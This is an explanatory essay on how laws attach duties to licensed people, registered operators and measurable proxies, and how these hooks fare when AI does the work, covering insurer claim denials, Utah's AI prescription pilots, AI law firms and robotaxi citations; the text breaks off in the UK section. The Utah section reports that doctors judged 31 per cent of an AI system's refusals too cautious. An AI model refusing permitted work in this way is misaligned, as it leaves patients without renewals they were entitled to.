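# Rules Tied to Human Actors and Measurable Inputs, and Whether They Hold for AI

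## What is a regulatory hook, and why do so many rest on a person or a quantity?

A regulatory hook is the person, organisation, identity or quantity to which a rule attaches its duties. Laws on road safety, medicine, finance and pollution all depend on hooks, because officials can rarely act directly on the harm a legislature wants to prevent. Legislators chose most current hooks when only humans could drive a car, sign an audit or open a bank account. Software now does a growing share of this work, and some of the old hooks are poorly suited to it.

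A single activity can have several regulatory hooks, as driving does. In most countries the state tests drivers and issues licences, which it can suspend. It registers each vehicle in somebody's name, so that the number plate in a speed camera's photograph can be traced to an address. It requires insurance, so that the victim of a crash can collect even from a driver with no savings. It also taxes fuel by the litre or gallon. None of the four prohibits hurting people, so a driver can meet them all and still run somebody over, or commit an offence by driving carefully on an empty road without a licence.

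The driver is a licensed person, a human who may do a regulated activity only after passing an entry test and who can lose that permission. A haulage company that needs a permit to run its lorries is a registered operator, meaning an organisation on an official list or with a permit, which is responsible for an activity whoever or whatever carries it out. The company keeps its duties when its drivers change. The fuel tax rests on a quantity, the litres burned. This is a proxy for road use, which is harder to meter. A proxy is something easy to observe that a rule uses in place of the harm or capability behind it. Some duties begin only when a measured proxy exceeds a certain value, called a threshold. In drink-driving law, alcohol in the blood is the proxy for impairment, and the threshold in most American states is 0.08 per cent.

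Most regulation works this way, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Regulation by generalization* (2007). Traffic law forbids driving through a red light, which is easier to prove than driving unsafely. American securities law bars company insiders from buying and selling their own firm's shares within six months, whether or not they used inside information. Travellers who carry more than $10,000 in cash across the US border must report it, although carrying it is legal, because people with that much cash are more likely than others to be laundering it.

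### Why not wait for the harm?

The obvious alternative to a hook is liability, under which the state lets people act freely but makes them pay for any damage. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that decide between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The second and third best explain why hooks exist. Suppose a driver with $20,000 in savings and no insurance causes $1 million of injury, and the victim has an even chance of tracing the car. The driver's expected payment is $10,000, or one per cent of the harm, which gives the driver little reason to take care. The problem is worse for harms that appear years later or come from many sources.

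A hook lets officials act before harm occurs. They can examine a driver before the first journey and read a fuel meter without knowing which car will crash. A licence also gives them a sanction that works on people without money, since a surgeon or a lorry driver can lose a livelihood. But regulators usually know less about a particular risk than the people who create it, so they demand too much care in some cases and too little in others. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and using both is generally better. Drivers are subject to both, since they must pass a test beforehand, can be sued afterwards, and must carry insurance so that a lawsuit is worth bringing.

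### People who can refuse

Some people make good hooks because wrongdoers need their help. Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. He called this "gatekeeper liability" when they could have prevented the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The accountant is the standard example. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, notes that a publicly traded American company must obtain a certified accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report. A company that falsifies its accounts must therefore get them past at least one outsider who could lose a licence.

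Kraakman thought bystanders should carry such a duty only under certain conditions, which Boatright (2007) condenses to three: direct deterrence of the wrongdoer fails, market incentives are inadequate, and legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to deter reliably at low cost. Huang's (2023) University of Chicago dissertation lists different conditions, including that the gatekeeper already have an incentive to keep watch. Boatright's version better explains why the law would impose a duty, since a gatekeeper whom the market already rewards for vigilance hardly needs one.

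Gatekeepers fail in well-known ways. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) observes that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to check. They may also put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. When several of them work on one transaction, their checks leave gaps, and a client who is refused can look for a more obliging gatekeeper. According to Van Loo, American agencies have partly solved that last problem by making the customer do the policing instead of a hired professional. For example, BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and losing BP's business hurts an operator far more than losing an auditor hurts a company.

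Another proposed fix, borrowed from anti-money-laundering law, would require gatekeepers only to report their suspicions to a regulator, and would give them immunity in return. Tuch favours the idea but shows that the scope of the immunity is hard to set. Broad immunity gives a bank less reason to keep checking after it has filed a report, but if the immunity is narrow, reporting is just one more duty for the bank.

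### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when its hook catches cases that lack the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when its hook misses cases that have that harm. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which relies on a generalisation about responsibility that everyone knows is wrong about some teenagers.

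Suppose a town has 500 fifteen-year-olds, 100 of whom would drive safely, and 500 sixteen-year-olds, 150 of whom would not. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes the 100 safe drivers (over-inclusion) and admits the 150 unsafe ones (under-inclusion), for a total of 250 errors. Raising the age to seventeen excludes every unsafe driver in both groups but also 450 safe ones, so sixteen produces fewer errors. But if one unsafe driver does as much harm as excluding ten safe drivers, the weighted total is 100 + (150 × 10) = 1,600 for sixteen and only 450 for seventeen. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it occurs.

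Judging each teenager individually would be what Schauer calls particularistic decision-making, in which officials treat a rule as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever it produces the wrong result. Under rule-based decision-making, they follow the rule even then. This can make decisions simpler and more predictable. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour has to measure a speed, while one instructed to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safety requires, and drivers have to guess what the officer will decide.

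Courts have sometimes objected to laws that punish a proxy for wrongdoing. New York once made it a crime to sell a magazine without its cover, because dishonest retailers were returning the covers for a refund and selling the rest. The state's highest court struck the law down in 1961 because some sellers might be innocent. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that a proxy adds a source of error. If 99 per cent of coverless sales are fraudulent, and prosecutors prove each sale to 99 per cent certainty, the chance of convicting a blameless person is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the offence were the fraud itself.

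They reply that ordinary trials rely on the same kind of inference, only less openly. Florida treats anyone with more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker, while Illinois requires proof of intent to sell but lets the jury infer it from the quantity. The comparison is persuasive, at least for proxies as reliable as these. But the argument depends heavily on the 99 per cent figure, and a proxy that reliable when the legislature adopts it may become less reliable later.

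Under-inclusion is also harder to repair than over-inclusion. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. Admitting a guide dog narrows the rule, and few people would object. Extending the rule to bears and pigs seems to take more authority, because whoever wrote it may have left them out on purpose. The same difficulty arises when a new technology moves an activity outside the wording of an old rule, because a judge who wants to cover the activity has to extend the rule rather than make an exception to it.

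### AI agents, computing power and legal persons

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts, with little human input per step. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a similar definition. The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The quantity that interests AI legislators most is computation, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of operations used to create a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model runs. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the expert report covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*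 (2026). A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Some laws now set a threshold for training compute.

The word "agent" misleads lawyers and programmers in different ways. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists think of two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective. The law of agency has three, because it also protects the outsider who deals with the agent and needs to know whether the principal will honor the deal. It also assumes that the agent is a person.

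An AI agent is nobody in this sense. Law imposes duties on persons, a class that includes companies as well as human beings, and AI agents are not in it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law, as things stand, with telling cows to follow it. (He would place duties on the agents themselves, a proposal that other scholars dispute.)

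Several American states deny legal personhood to AI by statute. Idaho's code, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, has done so since 2022. It also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects but expressly preserves it for corporations. North Dakota and Utah followed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which calls such laws premature.

English lawyers start from the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, concluded in July 2026 that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks existing law can generally handle this. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, though English judges have adopted earlier ones, as Legal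 IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes.

Regulatory hooks can be hard to apply even when there is a person to hold liable. Artzt and deVadoss observe in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that rules on authority, negligence, consent and record-keeping all presuppose human conduct. An organisation could once explain an event by pointing to the employee who approved it. When an AI agent takes the decisive step, there may be no such employee, even though the organisation remains answerable.

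### Five tests for a hook

No statute or scholar gives a general checklist for deciding whether a hook will hold. The five tests below combine the considerations above and apply to both licences and fuel meters.

1. Does the harm require the hooked thing? If the harm can occur without the licensed person or the measured quantity, perfect enforcement will still miss it. A fuel tax reaches only the driving that burns taxed fuel.

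2. Can officials observe it cheaply? A breathalyser gives a reading at the roadside. Police have no comparable instrument for tiredness, which also kills people.

3. Is it hard to substitute? This concerns what people do once the rule is in force. A Florida dealer can carry 27 grams at a time, and a company can change its auditor.

4. Is there someone to sanction? Officials have to be able to find a person or organisation with something to lose, whether money, liberty or permission to trade.

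5. Can the rule be updated? American states that lowered their blood-alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent had one number to change. Replacing the proxy itself takes a new measurement and usually a new political bargain.

The fifth test affects how much the others matter, because a legislature that can change a threshold within months can tolerate a proxy that gradually stops tracking the harm. If amending the statute takes years, the legislature has to choose a proxy that will keep tracking the harm until then.

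## What happens to a professional licence when AI does the work?

Doctors, lawyers, therapists, drivers and pilots all work under licences. Licensing is a good way to regulate work that needs a licensed person's time and attention, because officials can control the work by controlling the person. AI weakens that connection in two ways. In some services, no licensed person acts at all. In others, a licensed person gives the approval the law requires without really examining the case, which is called nominal sign-off. Nominal sign-off is older than AI, and there is much better evidence about it than about services where no licensed person acts.

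### What a licence supplies

A patient whose doctor renews a prescription for blood-pressure tablets has some assurance that the doctor is competent, because medical school and examinations serve as an entry test. The doctor also owes the patient two duties, which the law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) distinguishes. The duty of care requires competent work, so a doctor who overlooks a dangerous drug interaction may breach it. The duty of loyalty requires the doctor to put the patient first, so a doctor who prescribes a drug because its maker pays a commission may breach it even if the drug works. A licensing board can punish either breach, and the patient can sue the doctor, a named person who carries insurance.

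Software could supply some of what a professional licence provides. Developers can test a prescribing system on thousands of cases, far more than a medical examination covers, and a company can buy insurance. Loyalty is harder to ensure. Suppose two systems both choose a medically acceptable drug in 99 per cent of cases, but one always picks the most expensive acceptable drug because a manufacturer pays its developer. Both would get the same score on an accuracy test. Product liability, the law on defective goods, may not help either because, as ZwillGen points out, a product can be safe, work exactly as its makers intended and still work against the user's interests for somebody else's profit.

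Discipline also changes, because software has no livelihood to lose. A regulator has to threaten the company behind it instead, and that threat is only as strong as the company's stake in the market for the licensed work.

### When no licensed person acts

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. How those laws apply to software is less clear. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" already exclude AI or whether legislatures have to exclude it explicitly. An AI system is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to charge the company that offered it and show that the company was practising medicine without a licence.

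This failure is easy to notice, since a pharmacist who receives a prescription with no doctor's name on it knows something is unusual. Nominal sign-off is harder to notice because the prescription has a doctor's name on it, and the paperwork looks the same whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the case or one second.

### Signatures without examination

Many US states require one of a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) at the insurer Cigna. Cigna had listed tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it accepted each one. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took only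 10 seconds.

Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, about two months' work for 78 full-time doctors. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

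Requiring a doctor to review each denial had protected patients partly because the reviews were expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a proper review could cost, so the denials made financial sense only if nobody did the review.

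Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and said nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. The second point is fair, although patients still received the bills. Maryland's insurance officials saw "some red flags", and Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to believe that a review lasting seconds could satisfy a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A former Cigna executive,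 who had thought the system might be in a legal grey area, said the company's own lawyers had approved it.

The American mortgage industry had achieved much the same result as PxDx, a simple matching program, without any software making decisions. In some states a lender has to go to court to repossess a home, and supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears to know the facts of the loan. In 2010 lawyers for homeowners publicised the testimony of Jeffrey Stephan, a GMAC Mortgage employee who had been signing about 10,000 documents a month without checking them, or about one a minute over 22 eight-hour days. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing". GMAC and other lenders suspended many repossessions, and in 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses.

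The settlement required the companies to base affidavits on personal knowledge and barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. Cigna, by contrast, sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

In both affairs the law used a signature as a proxy for an examination, and the firms found they could produce the signature without the examination. AI is likely to make this more tempting. It can prepare far more cases for signature than a matching list or a room of clerks, and it can attach a plausible explanation to each, which gives the signer less reason to look further.

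### Would a careful reviewer catch the mistakes?

Cigna's doctors did not try to review the claims. Legislators who require human oversight usually assume that a person who did try would catch the errors. Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared that assumption with the research. The 41 policies he examined restricted decisions made by software alone, required that officials be free to overrule it, or required "meaningful" human involvement. He found that people generally could not do what the policies expected. They deferred to software when it was wrong, and when they overruled it they often made the decision worse.

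Green concluded that oversight rules can do harm, because they reassure the public about faulty algorithms and shift blame for failures to the human operator. He would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

A randomised trial from 2025 supports his pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from GPT-4o. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9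 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors caused the whole gap, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

The trial was small, and three errors in six cases is a far higher error rate than a doctor would see in practice. But rare errors are probably harder to catch, since a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct renewals has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

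Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is worrying for any rule that relies on doctors to correct a machine.

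The number of accounts alone can make human review impossible. ZwillGen imagines one human adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts managed by AI agents. An adviser who worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else would have 12 minutes a year for each account.

Companies often defend their oversight by reporting how often the human agrees with the machine. Suppose a system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases. A perfect reviewer agrees with it 97 per cent of the time, while a reviewer who approves everything agrees 100 per cent. High agreement can therefore mean that the software is good or that the reviewer isn't checking. A regulator could find out which by planting known errors, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test the screeners.

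### Reserving the decision to a licensed human

California responded to systems like PxDx with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and prohibits health insurers from letting an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The wording covers simple matching lists as well as the most advanced models, so insurers cannot avoid the law by arguing that their software isn't AI.

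The law lets insurers approve claims automatically. This is sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial hurts the patient. Doctors can then focus their time on the decisions where patients need protection.

The weakness of SB 1120's reliance on licensed doctors is that they already signed every denial under Cigna's PxDx system. The law is more explicit about what doctors must consider, but it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per doctor. A regulator still has to find out whether the doctor examined the case. The law lets state officials inspect the software, and Cigna's scorecards suggest that insurers already hold figures on each doctor's output. If officials asked for those figures, they could easily spot a doctor who had rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

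Illinois went further for mental health with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025. The act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

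The Illinois law addresses both failures, though not equally well. A company that sells an "AI therapist" in the state has no licensed person to point to, so the violation is easy to prove. But the law lets AI draft a treatment plan if a licensed therapist reviews and approves it, and that approval, like any other, can become a formality. The law also depends on what a service calls itself. Someone who describes a panic attack to a general-purpose chatbot may have much the same conversation as on a therapy app, and the chatbot's maker can say it never offered therapy.

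### The case for relaxing licences

Economists complained about the costs of keeping decisions for licensed humans long before AI. The 2015 White House report *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* cited estimates that licensing raises prices by 3 to 16 per cent. Most of the research it reviewed found no improvement in quality or safety, though the report acknowledged that quality is hard to measure.

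AI could reduce prices by far more than that. In Utah, the company Doctronic charges $4 for an AI system to renew a prescription. In England, the AI law firm Garfield will draft a letter demanding payment of a debt for £2 and file a small claim for £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*. A small business owed £500 could easily spend that much on a solicitor, so without Garfield it would often write off the debt. Likewise, some patients who use Doctronic would otherwise go without their tablets. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, says the pilot addresses provider shortages and cost.

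Doctronic makes a larger claim. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem arises because people have difficulty getting the prescription. If the same proportion applies to deaths, this difficulty causes up to 37,500 of them a year. That figure far overstates how many lives quick renewals could save, because Pavelle includes people who cannot afford the medicine itself.

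Doctors object that a prescription renewal is also a check-up. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This objection is strong for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, but weak for those who would have seen nobody. Weighing it requires knowing how many of each use the service, which Utah does not yet know. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page published by Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months into the pilot, reported that the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

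The access argument does not apply to insurance denials, where the licensed reviewer protects the patient from the insurer. Removing the reviewer saves the insurer money without treating anyone. Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care cheaply. That may be true, but without a review nobody knows which care is unnecessary.

### Utah's pilots

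Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs. The patient answers a chatbot's questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for an existing prescription. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances.

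Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a pilot design in which Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a 10 per cent sample.) The system would then work alone and call a doctor only when its own rules require one. About seven months in, the pilot was still in the first stage.

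The first phase works as an entry test on real patients. If a system makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent renewals is (1 − *p*)^250. This falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 1.2 per cent, so a clean record over 250 renewals is compatible with a serious error in about one renewal in 84. After 1,250 fully reviewed renewals with no serious errors, the rate that can't be ruled out falls to about one in 400. That is useful evidence for a small pilot, but weak evidence for a service that might handle millions of renewals, where one error in 400 would affect thousands of patients.

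So far the numbers are small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. In the results for the first five months, the 97 per cent included any renewal that either of two doctors considered appropriate, while the first doctor alone agreed 91 per cent of the time. The gap is less serious than it looks, because doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. But both doctors rejected the AI's decision over safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

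In the later phases, doctors will see the requests that the system flags as doubtful, but the dangerous renewals are the ones it wrongly classifies as routine. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in the public documents showing that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Doctronic's doctors judged 31 per cent of the system's refusals too cautious, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer needless refusals would help patients, but the same adjustment could let through more renewals that a doctor ought to see.

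The state has kept some of the safeguards a licence provides. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, requires it to send monthly reports, and leaves it open to lawsuits from patients. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. A medical board usually has to hold a hearing before it revokes a licence, so in this respect Utah has more control over the software than over a doctor.

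A patient's position is weaker. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain to a board about a named clinician. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The right to sue that the agreement preserves may therefore be hard to use. Utah's slides list clearer liability terms, better record-keeping and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

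Utah's medical board learned of the pilot from the news and called for its immediate suspension in spring 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied, accurately, that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, but it did not address the board's concern about what happens when that review stops. The two have since formed a working group.

Federal law is another difficulty. The law professor Sara Gerke says in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state sandbox can waive only state rules. An AI prescriber may therefore still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA's current position, which a new administration could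 change.

Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. In autumn 2026 it let Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams through a service that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The stakes are lower than for heart drugs because Nolla treats only adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral medicines. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, while legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services outright.

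### Licensing the firm

England and Wales had less need to suspend their rules, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) already licenses law firms as well as lawyers. In spring 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The authorisation makes the firm a registered operator.

To reduce the risk, the SRA does not allow Garfield to propose case law, since language models tend to invent cases. Garfield must also carry insurance and get the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. This is the main difference from Utah, where the company is responsible and no individual doctor clearly is. An English client can sue an insured firm, and the responsible solicitor's licence is also at risk.

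The client's approval is probably the weakest of these protections. A shopkeeper can confirm that a customer owes £3,000, but might not notice a mistake in the legal argument they hired a law firm to make.

Garfield's lawyers therefore also check the documents that its language models draft. Its co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that the lawyers rarely change anything, and that human review may soon do more harm than good. He may be right. A tired lawyer can introduce errors into a correct document, and Green's review found that human corrections often make matters worse. But lawyers who signed off documents with little checking would also make few corrections. The SRA could ask Garfield to plant errors in a sample of documents and count how many the lawyers catch before it lets the firm drop the check.

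The SRA authorised a second firm of this kind, LawFairy, in February 2026. It handles immigration cases, mostly by applying fixed eligibility rules, and passes questions of judgement, such as an applicant's credibility, to a human. As of April, no other jurisdiction had authorised AI firms in this way. The approach suits narrow, standardised work, where the regulator can examine the whole process in advance. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who advises the International Bar Association on AI, doubts that complaints systems are ready for cases where no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

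### Registering the designer

Trading firms met the problem of speed earlier than doctors or lawyers. An algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time a trader needs to read one, so approval of each order was never realistic. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, moved the licence to an earlier stage. Since January 2017 the person at a brokerage firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares has had to register as a securities trader, as has anyone who supervises that work from day to day. Both must pass an exam on trading rules, and FINRA can bar them from the industry. (Some markets also put identifiers on algorithmic orders, which helps to trace a bad order to its source.)

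The same idea would make a named doctor answerable for the PxDx list itself. Reviewing the 17,800 extra nerve-test denials individually, at five minutes each, would take almost 1,500 hours a year. A specialist could study the rule behind them thoroughly in a week, and a medical board would know which doctor to question if the rule was bad. This would focus a doctor's attention on a decision that affects thousands of people, though patients with unusual conditions would still need individual review.

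The exam FINRA requires for designers of trading algorithms covers securities regulation, but many software failures have nothing to do with ignorance of the rules. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. A designer at the firm could have known every trading rule and still not prevented the loss.

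FINRA's authority is also limited to brokerage firms and the people who work for or with them. If a broker buys a finished algorithm from a software company, the company's programmers don't have to register. Somebody at the broker who monitors the algorithm must register, but may know little about how it works. This gap will matter more as firms build services on general-purpose models from AI companies, whose engineers may never learn that a model is being used to trade shares or renew prescriptions.

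American pension law offers one way to close this gap. As ZwillGen explains, a company that exercises discretionary control over a pension plan's assets owes duties of loyalty and prudence to the plan's members, even if it has no direct relationship with them. Legislators could extend these duties to developers whose agents make decisions about money or health. They would have to divide the duties carefully, because the developer shapes the model's general behaviour while the clinic or broker sets its goals. If a model favoured expensive drugs, for example, the clinic would be responsible if it had told the model to do so, and the developer if it had built in the preference.

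## Who is the driver or pilot when no human is in control?

In late September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody at the wheel, so there was no driver to name on a ticket for a moving violation. According to Newsday (2025), they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

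Parking tickets worked as usual because a car's registered owner, in this case Waymo, has to pay them no matter who parked the car. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars collected 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008. The U-turn rule applied to the same cars on the same streets, but it depended on a human driver.

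Transport regulators are now replacing the licensed driver or pilot with a company registered as the operator. They have gone further than regulators in medicine or law, partly because a doctor can at least nominally sign off on a prescription that software wrote, while a car makes a U-turn before anyone can approve it.

### California's notices to the manufacturer

California had passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it took effect only in July 2026. The law lets a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves the notice in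 the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

A DMV spokesman quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". Holding the manufacturer responsible is sensible, because a passenger in the back seat could not have prevented the U-turn and only the manufacturer can change the software that caused it.

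But the notice carries no fine. A briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), lists no penalty for receiving one and says it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do in response. A human who made the same U-turn would pay a fine and could eventually lose the licence. The manufacturer can lose its permit for failing to forward a notice to the DMV, but police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends on companies to report their own violations and may never learn of a notice that a company withholds. Requiring police to file a copy would close this gap at little cost.

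It is also unclear how often police use the notices. California DMV rules require companies to report them, so the state should be able to count them, but there appears to be no published total for the first five months and no public report of a company being penalised because of one.

The DMV has more power through the permits that companies need to operate. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did either. In August 2023 robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stalled at intersections and blocked emergency crews. The DMV let the service continue but got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, and Cruise never again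 carried passengers without a driver.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules, which let the department limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. These smaller penalties matter because officials are more likely to use them. The state will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

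### How Britain divides up the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more ambitious. It takes apart the legal role of the driver and gives the pieces to different parties.

The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company, usually a manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. To be approved, the vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

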